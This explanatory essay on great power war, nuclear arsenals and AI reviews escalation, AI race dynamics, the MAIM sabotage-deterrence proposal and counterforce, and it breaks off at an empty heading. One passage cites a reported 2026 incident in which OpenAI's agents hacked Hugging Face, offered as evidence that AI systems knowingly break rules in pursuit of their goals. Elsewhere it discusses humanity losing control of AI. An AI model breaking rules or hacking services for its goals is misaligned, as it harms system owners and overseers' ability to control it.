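# Great power conflict, nuclear war and AI as linked catastrophic risks, and how policy elites assess them

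## Background: the three risks, the terms and the people who assess them

War between great powers, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are three possible sources of worldwide catastrophe. A great power is a state able to project military force far beyond its own region; in 2026 the term covers mainly the United States, China and Russia. All three have nuclear weapons, and the United States and China lead the world in AI. Each danger can make the others more likely, but specialists have tended to study them separately, with strategists working on war, arms control experts on nuclear weapons and computer scientists on AI.

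### Catastrophes and risk factors

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that seriously harms humanity worldwide, such as one that kills many millions. The term has no agreed threshold. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI, cite an early definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which a disaster with 10,000 deaths might not qualify and one with 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, would. The chapter's own threshold is one million deaths, occurring over minutes to several years and across several regions of the world. The choice of threshold matters more for weapons than for most other hazards, because a military disaster could plausibly kill hundreds of thousands of people, or a few million, which is close to that threshold. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or of a collapse from which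 humanity never recovers.

The philosopher Toby Ord added the idea of a risk factor, which he took from public health. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely but is not itself the catastrophe. Researchers who measure the global burden of disease sort ill health by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also estimate how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking is not a disease, but it contributes to several. Ord proposed asking, in the same way, how much total existential risk would fall if a great power war could not happen this century. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total were 10 per cent and would drop to 8 per cent without great power war. Great power war would then account for two percentage points of risk, even though a list of causes would record them under entries such as "nuclear war" or "engineered pandemic".

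Nuclear war belongs on the list of causes. In *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), Ord named it, along with climate change, as a man-made existential risk that already exists. Nuclear war could kill directly, through blast, fire and radiation, and perhaps also through smoke that blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, though scientists dispute how severe that effect would be. Great power war does most of its damage to humanity's prospects indirectly, by making nuclear use more likely, pushing governments to rush dangerous technologies into service, and ending the cooperation that other global problems require. But the distinction between causes and risk factors is not sharp. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, almost all of them with conventional weapons, and would pass every threshold above. Anyone who counts deaths in the millions therefore has to call great power war a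 catastrophe as well as a risk factor, though someone who worries about extinction can call it only a risk factor.

### The vocabulary of nuclear strategy

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. NATO, the Western alliance, practised it in the Cold War by warning that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe might bring nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the weapons behind it would survive an attack, so strategists care a great deal about second strike, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Britain, for example, always has a submarine on patrol that could still fire if London were destroyed. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), judge that keeping a secure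 second strike is perhaps the most important reason all nuclear-armed states continue to modernize their forces.

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first, even in a crisis. For example, two states whose submarines are both safely hidden gain nothing by shooting early. Missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads undermine this stability when both rivals keep them in silos. According to Kristensen and Korda, one such missile can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos. The side that fires first therefore gains an advantage, and leaders who fear an attack come under pressure to launch before it arrives.

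Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. It includes the satellite that detects a launch, the officer who reports it and the coded message sent to a missile crew.

Escalation is a rise in the scale or violence of a conflict, and it comes in three kinds.

- **Intended:** a government that is losing a conventional war fires one small nuclear weapon to frighten its enemy into stopping.
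- **Inadvertent:** an air force bombs a base to destroy conventional missiles, hits nuclear ones too, and so convinces the other side that an attempt to disarm it has begun.
- **Accidental:** a faulty sensor reports incoming missiles that do not exist, and the country under imaginary attack launches its own.

Inadvertent escalation is easier now that nuclear and conventional forces are more intertwined, a problem specialists call entanglement. Kristensen and Korda point out that five states (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) field missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so the target cannot tell which kind an incoming missile carries. Two episodes in 2025 came close to the textbook case. In May, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles. In June, according to SIPRI (2026), Ukraine used more than 100 smuggled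 drones against Russian airbases and reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Wilfred Wan, who directs SIPRI's work on weapons of mass destruction, argues in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) that the June attack might have ended catastrophically if Moscow had seen it as a deliberate Western attempt to cripple its nuclear forces. In the end, India and Pakistan took deliberate steps to keep their fighting conventional, and Russia did not answer with nuclear weapons. These outcomes may reflect restraint or luck, and two cases are too few to tell which.

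### The arsenals in 2026

Nine states had nuclear weapons in January 2026. In SIPRI's estimates of their holdings below, deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile includes deployed warheads and those in storage, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
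| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads, which they do more slowly each year. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). By its count, the usable stockpile has already grown by about 130 warheads in a year, although part of that increase comes from a reassessment of Russia's forces rather than new warheads.

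China's arsenal is growing faster than any other, but the pace is unclear. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* cites the US Defense Department's December 2025 report to Congress, which put the stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and the low 600s through 2024, and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The same report recorded slower production in 2024 without explaining it. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put the number at about 600, with more in production, and SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 during 2025. To get from 620 to 1,000 by the start of 2030, China would have to add some 95 warheads a year. It was not adding them that fast in 2025, but it may yet, depending largely on how quickly it fills its new silos and produces plutonium and enriched uranium.

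President Donald Trump said in November 2026 that China would "catch us within 10 years", according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. If he meant the whole American stockpile, China would need about 300 new warheads a year. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia.

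Observers disagree more about the purpose of China's nuclear build-up than about its size. Many in Washington think China is racing toward parity and abandoning minimum deterrence, its old practice of keeping only a small force for retaliation. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, finds a different reading in Chinese sources, in which the force has followed the leadership's view of the main adversary since the 1960s, first the Soviet Union and now the United States. Kristensen and Korda's assessment fits Zhang's fairly well. They think that warheads on alert, together with the early-warning system China is developing, would serve to strengthen its second strike. The two readings are not strictly incompatible, because a force large enough to survive an American attack will look threatening to Washington whatever China intended.

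No treaty now limits any of the three largest arsenals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic (roughly, long-range) warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles, and provided for on-site inspections, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* recounts. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that Washington was not interested because it did not want to cap its own forces while China's were growing. It also reports that Washington will consider a new agreement only if China joins. Moscow wants Britain and France included as well. China has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal.

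Accounts differ on whether an informal understanding replaced the treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, whereas Kommersant describes the two governments as lacking even an unspoken understanding. Some Cold War agreements survive, including one from 1971 on reducing the risk of nuclear war. They serve as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, that lower the chance of misreading a rival, but they don't limit either side's forces. Outsiders also lost their best data when the treaty ended, because official figures on deployed forces came from its declarations. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the statement by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' expert board that accompanies its symbolic Doomsday Clock, had urged both governments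 to keep to the limits and exchange data even without the treaty.

### AI and the security services

AI is a family of techniques. The best-known systems of 2026 are general-purpose models, which private companies train on vast quantities of text and other data, and which can write software, analyse images and work through long tasks with little supervision. Much of the strategic debate concerns what may come next: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, which causes some confusion.)

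Armed forces already use AI in combat. A chapter by Maas and colleagues, which dates from before 2025, quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz as saying that most military uses of AI were in their infancy and lay in logistics and training. SIPRI's account of 2025 describes AI-assisted targeting, autonomous weapons and drone swarms as routine in armed conflicts. Wan cites reports that Israel used AI to inform targeting in Gaza, and notes the wave of AI-generated content that accompanied the fighting between India and Pakistan. A separate SIPRI project with the United Nations disarmament office concluded that advances in civilian AI could also undermine international security in many ways. SIPRI's yearbook gives the example of AI making powerful methods in the life sciences faster and more widely accessible. According to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*,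 governments increasingly accept the need to manage the risks from both military and civilian AI, and have set up new forums to do so.

### The people who judge the risks

Policy elites are serving and former officials, legislators and military officers, together with the think-tank and academic experts who advise them. Intelligence services write secret and public threat assessments, and defence ministries publish their own, such as the Pentagon's annual report on China. Some governments keep risk registers, which rank possible disasters by likelihood and impact. Think tanks like SIPRI work from open sources, including satellite images. Leaders compare views at summits, most recently in Shenzhen in November 2026, when Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Unofficial dialogues, often called "track two", let retired officials and scholars from rival countries talk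 without committing their governments.

Their record on nuclear weapons gives some idea of how far to trust them. Insiders and outsiders give similar estimates of things that can be counted. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, and SIPRI's figure is 4,400. Forecasts have been less accurate. In 2020 the United States predicted a significant increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, but in March 2026 the State Department reported no sign of a large one. The chance of a great power war and AI's effect on that chance are harder still to assess, because satellites can't observe them. Judgments about them depend heavily on the frame, which is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who causes it and what to do about it. For example, "sprint to parity" and "old strategy, new adversary" are different frames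 for the same Chinese silos.

### Where the three risks meet

Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons will soon pose a global catastrophic risk, because swarms remain an expensive way to kill on that scale when nuclear weapons already exist. They see much more danger in AI's interaction with nuclear arsenals, which can happen in three ways.

Rivalry over AI could lead to war. A government that believed a competitor was about to gain a lasting advantage from AI might try sabotage or force while it still could. The rivalry could also worsen an existing dispute, such as the one over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In Ord's terms, AI would then be a risk factor for great power war, which is itself a risk factor for nuclear war.

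AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack by helping an adversary find its mobile missiles and submarines. Actualno's *Страх в Китай* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times report, describes a review of more than 100 Chinese studies, some of which warn that faster American detection and targeting could expose more of China's arsenal and, in the extreme case, make a first strike look feasible. These warnings are evidence of fear, but they don't establish that the United States has such capabilities. Even so, strategic stability depends on what each side believes about its own survival, and building more missiles is an obvious response for a state that doubts it could retaliate.

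AI could also enter nuclear decisions. Kristensen and Korda say it is clear that AI already contributes to many NC3 systems. They report that it is generally assumed to be used mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and not for targeting, crisis advice or launch authority, but secrecy makes this hard to check. US Strategic Command has said that it wants AI to improve decision-making. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences respond, according to Actualno's summary, that faster American decisions could leave rivals less time to react. Other Chinese authors worry that commanders will trust automated assessments too much. The usual answer is human control, the principle that a person and not a machine decides on nuclear use, which Xi and President Joe Biden endorsed in 2024. What counts as human control is disputed, because a president who has five minutes to approve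 a computer's reading of the radar makes the final decision but has little time to check that reading.

Wan thinks that diplomats have focused too narrowly on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and that entanglement and the spread of conflict into space and cyberspace are arguably more worrying. Others expect AI to help. In *How artificial intelligence can support peace*, Hegre (2025) argues for using AI in conflict forecasting and scenario modelling, which could give governments earlier warning of a war and more time to prevent it. Chinese military institutes are studying whether AI could protect China's nuclear forces, which would strengthen the second-strike capability that other uses of AI threaten. Neither benefit is guaranteed. Governments may fail to act on a forecast of war, or may prepare to fight the war instead of trying to prevent it.

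## How rivalry over AI could lead to war between nuclear powers

For the United States and China to go to war over AI, each government would first have to see the other's AI programme as a threat. One of them would then have to conclude that the other was about to gain an irreversible lead, and prefer war now to living with that lead, even though its opponent has nuclear weapons. Analysts disagree about each of these steps. AI could also contribute less directly, by making it harder for the great powers to back out of a smaller war that had drawn them in.

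### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make its rivals less safe. The rivals arm in response, and everybody ends up with more weapons but no more security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds on this idea. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They argue that states compete because no higher authority will protect them, not because they want to dominate anyone.

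AI probably makes the dilemma worse than tanks or ships do. The same model can help to design a medicine or a cyberattack, so a rival can't easily tell a civilian programme from a military one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that analysts can't count AI as they do planes and missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it was falling behind, or that it was ahead, in which case both might enter a war expecting to win. Secret cyberattacks add to the uncertainty, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already compromised its forces.

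Some specialists doubt that competition over AI is an "arms race". Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report Paul Scharre's 2021 argument that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a countable weapon, and that military spending on it fell far short of the growth rates of real arms races. Scharre thought the competition looked more like an ordinary security dilemma. It may still be dangerous. The United States and China are rivals, and Kempkey and colleagues also cite research in which arms races between existing rivals went with a markedly higher probability of war. But states that expect to fight have reason to arm, so this correlation doesn't show how much of the danger comes from the arming itself.

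### The fear of a permanent lead

Some people think a state that falls behind in AI may never catch up, even though it could make up a shortage of tanks by building more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual reasoning. AGI would automate most labour, including scientific research, so the state that controlled it would pull ahead in wealth and technology, and then in military power. If AI systems also took over improving AI, each improvement might speed up the next, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

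Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of superiority. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact, perhaps through a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would neutralise the deterrents as well. Whether AI could do that is disputed, but a government might fear it long before the dispute is settled.

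There are good reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A state at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive edge over one at level 29. The leader would therefore have to get far ahead, but rivals can stay close by training their own systems on the outputs of the leader's model or by stealing the model. Observers generally rate AI companies' security at two or three on one five-level scale, where five means holding off the best-resourced state spies. An intelligence explosion might also leave nobody in control of the resulting AI, in which case the leading state couldn't use its advantage.

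Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, have pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state which fully automated its AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. The disagreement is about how fast research would move. If it ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be worth thirty months of progress at today's rate. Nobody knows whether research will accelerate that much, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can't rest their security on the hope that it won't. Their argument is the stronger one for assessing the risk of war, because a government could attack out of mistaken fear as readily as justified fear.

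### Why a declining state might attack

Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents for wanting to strike a rival before it grows too strong, though neither attack happened. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

In his 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, given how destructive war is. In principle, the two sides could agree beforehand on a division similar to the war's likely result and avoid the fighting. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. Robert Powell developed the point, arguing that bargains break down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

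A two-period example shows how. Two states dispute something worth 1 in each period, such as influence over a region, and one of them is declining. If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability p, and the winner keeps the prize for both periods. If it fights later, it wins with a lower probability q. War reduces its payoff by c in either case. Fighting now is therefore worth 2p − c. If it waits, the most its rival can offer in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rival needs to offer only enough to prevent a war, which is q − c, or nothing if q − c is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + max(0, q − c).

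With p = 0.7 throughout, the choice looks like this:

| Situation | Fight now | Wait (at most) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep decline, cheap war (q = 0.1, c = 0.2) | 1.2 | 1.0 | Attack |
| Steep decline, costly war (q = 0.1, c = 0.5) | 0.9 | 1.0 | Wait |
| No decline, cheap war (q = 0.7, c = 0.2) | 1.2 | 1.5 | Wait |
| Steep decline, costly war, and domination worse than nothing by 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Attack |

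When war does little damage and the decline is steep, the declining state attacks even though both sides would prefer a different outcome. Suppose war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.2. Its expected gain from war is then 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, against 1.2 for the declining state. Both would be better off dividing the total of 2 peacefully, with 1.4 for the declining state and 0.6 for the rising one. But the declining state can collect only 1 in the first period, so it would have to trust its rival to hand over another 0.4 in the second, when the rival would no longer have any reason to do so.

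Raising the cost of war reduces the incentive to attack. With these odds, attacking is worse than waiting once c passes 0.4, and if c is above 1, even a state certain of victory does better to wait. Nuclear deterrence works in roughly this way, but fear can undo it, as the last line of the table shows. The original example assumes that the worst peaceful outcome is getting nothing. If domination by the rival is worse than that, attacking can again be better than waiting, even at a cost that previously ruled it out. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether leaders see a rival's superintelligence as a serious disadvantage or as the end of their state.

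The example is much simpler than a real rivalry over AI. In the example, both sides know p, q and c, whereas real governments would have to guess whether a rival's project would produce superintelligence, a useful product or very little. War and peace are the only options, with no sabotage, sanctions or inspections in between. Victory settles the dispute for good, though bombing data centres would more likely delay an AI programme than end it. The rising state cannot slow down or prove that it has. Somebody always controls the new source of power, but AI might not be under anyone's control.

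### Whether a nuclear power would do it

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and air strikes would mean going to war with a nuclear-armed state over an activity that looks harmless. But they also note that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The Cuban case only partly supports the idea that a state would attack, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and the crisis ended in a bargain.

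The danger of preventive war depends on whether leaders take the prospect of superintelligence seriously before anyone has built it. Disbelief would make an attack less likely, but Rendall and colleagues observe that it would also make governments careless about the risk of losing control of the technology.

A crisis over Taiwan is easier to imagine because the dispute already exists. The more leaders believe that national power depends on AI, the more reason they have to fight for the island's chip factories, even if they have no theory of superintelligence.

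### Smaller wars that draw in great powers

Great powers could also end up fighting because somebody else started a war. Kempkey and colleagues represent this route as a product of four terms:

**rate of smaller conflicts × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × share that diplomacy fails to contain**

They call the result a probability, but because the first term is a rate, it is really an expected number of wars. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose that a decade brings 20 smaller conflicts of the relevant kind, that a fifth of them draw in great powers on opposing sides, that a tenth of those escalate and that diplomacy contains 95 per cent of the escalations. The expected number of great power wars is then 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.02 a decade. If diplomacy contained only 90 per cent, that number would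 double, as it would if there were twice as many smaller conflicts.

A second formula covers slower effects. It multiplies the existing rate of great power crises by the share that turn into wars and by an "instability effect". A value of 1 means that small wars don't affect relations between the great powers. Values above 1 mean that small wars worsen those relations, for example by unsettling alliances, spreading disinformation or testing new weapons in combat.

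The Cold War is an awkward case for this argument because, by Kempkey and colleagues' count, none of its dozens of proxy wars, in which the superpowers backed opposing sides, became a great power war. They think the risk was high but well managed, thanks to tested lines of communication, hours in which to decide, and enough distance between the superpowers and their clients to keep local wars from spreading. As evidence that the risk was high, they cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in US early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, which found that the commitment failed to prevent escalation 41 per cent of the time.

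The false alarms are weak evidence about whether proxy wars escalate, because they came from the warning systems and not from proxy wars. The count of zero escalations to direct war holds only for the United States and the Soviet Union, since Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years. Even if 40 proxy wars had passed without escalation, the true risk could still have been as high as about 7 per cent per war.

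AI could weaken the old safeguards against war. An autonomous drone might hit a great power's forces by mistake, and fake video might discredit genuine messages in a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues regard the South China Sea as the most acute current case, because a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal could trigger the American treaty commitment to defend the Philippines. Yet AI may also improve early warning, and the use of proxies can limit escalation. From 2014 to 2022, Russia pursued its aims in Ukraine's Donbas region through local forces. Its open invasion then brought on the wider confrontation with NATO.

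The war in Ukraine has also become a testing ground for military AI. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons from the battlefield. Kempkey and colleagues are close to certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes great power war more likely, partly because cheap drones have made massed armoured attacks extremely expensive, which favours the defender. They judge it "somewhat likely" that proxy conflicts will increase the chance of great power war, but stress that they are confident only about the direction of the change and that the increase may be small. They don't estimate the total risk of great power war, so nobody can use their work to calculate what share of it comes from smaller conflicts.

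### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to turn to sabotage before war, and they think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that sought sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project. The rivals might begin with covert operations to spoil a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centres. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, includes the data centres' energy infrastructure as a possible target.

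Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI states are already in the position the proposal describes, because AI projects are so easy to disrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja point to lax security at most companies, a fragile supply chain for chips, and data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. To make the situation less dangerous, the proposal advises states to say in advance how they would escalate, keep data centres away from cities, let rivals inspect them, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a rush to build superintelligence.

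A state practising MAIM threatens to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation being certain, or even on the victim being able to identify the saboteur.

In the two-period example, the declining state could also choose sabotage. In the table's costly-war case, fighting was worth 0.9 and waiting 1. Suppose the state can spend 0.1 on sabotage that keeps its later chance of victory at 0.7. Its rival must then keep making concessions in the second period, so sabotage is worth 1 + (0.7 − 0.5) − 0.1 = 1.1, more than either alternative. But if sabotage might set off a war costing 2, as much as the prize is worth over both periods, waiting is better once the chance of that war exceeds about 6 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate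 the dispute over MAIM, whose supporters think states can keep the risk of escalation low and whose critics mostly disagree.

Sabotage also depends on knowing what to hit and when. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium on frontier AI, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. That plan assumed that outsiders could observe AI progress and interrupt it in time. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis thinks fully automated AI research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They answer that most projections are for months to years, that spies watch rival technology anyway, and that inspections would give more warning. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because both concern something that has never happened. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum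 argue that better algorithms and distributed training may eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which would leave little to watch or bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a stopgap for "some years".

Critics also ask what exactly would trigger sabotage. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, argues that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line, and that AI research has no equivalent. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, the "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research fully autonomously. They add that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

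I find this comparison only half convincing, and so might a planner in Beijing.

 

The move from AI-assisted research to fully automated research could be gradual and hidden inside a company, unlike a power grid failure, which everyone notices. Rendall and colleagues think this shift may already be in its early stages, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents.

The most serious objections concern escalation. The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. They also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter. A state would lose about as much by halting its programme as it would if the programme were sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even then, the threat would force the racing state to spend heavily on protection and give it a reason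 to avoid the riskiest methods. Fortifying the project would also reveal the state's intentions, and other states could then consider "sober next steps".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about this situation. If AI projects became hard to hack or infiltrate, missiles would be the only credible threat left, and a state might fire them at the wrong data centre. They add that MAIM would work only if all the main governments believed in it, and that a government that hadn't understood the threat could cross the line by accident. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

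Their broader defence is that any contest for superintelligence carries these dangers, and that critics wrongly blame MAIM for them. This is a good answer to people who would rather race, but a weaker one to people who would rather negotiate limits. Hendrycks and Khoja do argue that states will accept inspections only under pressure. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that the pressure could produce enough hostility to wreck cooperation, and they leave open whether states should try MAIM at all.

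### The case for racing and the case against

Many people in American politics and industry would rather win the contest than restrain it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Supporters of racing argue that AGI will soon be feasible and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive advantage, which an authoritarian state could use to make its dominance permanent. They also argue that some other state is already racing or soon will be, so a country that holds back gives the advantage to a less scrupulous rival.

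Advocates also expect a lead to make the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* reportedly had some influence in Washington, argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to get safety right, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Safety researchers may also need to study the most advanced systems, in which case slowing AI development would slow their work too.

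A lead can also deter war, because a rival that is already far behind has little to gain from attacking. In the two-period example, a state with no better than an even chance of winning now never gains by attacking, provided its rival offers it enough in the meantime. But the leader must first pull away from a rival that still thinks it could win, and while it does so, preventive war is attractive to that rival. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would not attack during this period.

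Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model AI rivalry as a game in which two states each choose to race or hold back. The table shows their revised payoffs for one of the states. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
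| After doubting a decisive lead | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The case for racing treats AI rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because it would increase several dangers, including preventive war, nuclear instability, misuse and loss of control. Technical work on making AI obey its designers would address only some of these. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time. Racing also leaves less time for the technical work. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

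Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive lead then reduce the reward for racing alone. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this slightly overstates their case, because a state in the third row still never does worse by racing and does better if its rival races. The advice changes only in the last step, where cooperation makes mutual restraint worth 5 and a state does best by matching its rival's choice. Yet they decline to estimate how likely that cooperation is, and they take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

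The disagreement is largely about what China will do. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no true race yet, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and anyone could download many leading models. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, still thought in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They suggested that American talk of a race could provoke one. They also noted that Washington had allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. A hawk could reply that a secret programme would leave few public traces, and that China's current behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do once AGI looks close.

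Rendall and colleagues see three risks in an AI race: the United States might lose, the race might provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one, or humanity might lose control of AI altogether, so that neither side wins. They cite investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of their goals. The risk of losing control gives rivals a common interest in caution, but also another motive for attack, because a runaway system in one country would threaten all the others.

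Even states that distrust each other could act on the common interest. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or misfired Soviet warhead would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way. A government could publish them without waiting for a treaty, and its rivals would have their own reasons to adopt them.

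## Whether AI could take away the ability to retaliate

Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces "counterforce", and one so thorough that no retaliation follows a "splendid first strike". Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in a *Foreign Affairs* article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, whether AI could make such a strike possible. They discussed the question again in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. They think deterrence will probably survive, but they are not very reassured, because states that fear their weapons could be destroyed may do dangerous things to protect them.

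### What the attacker has to get right

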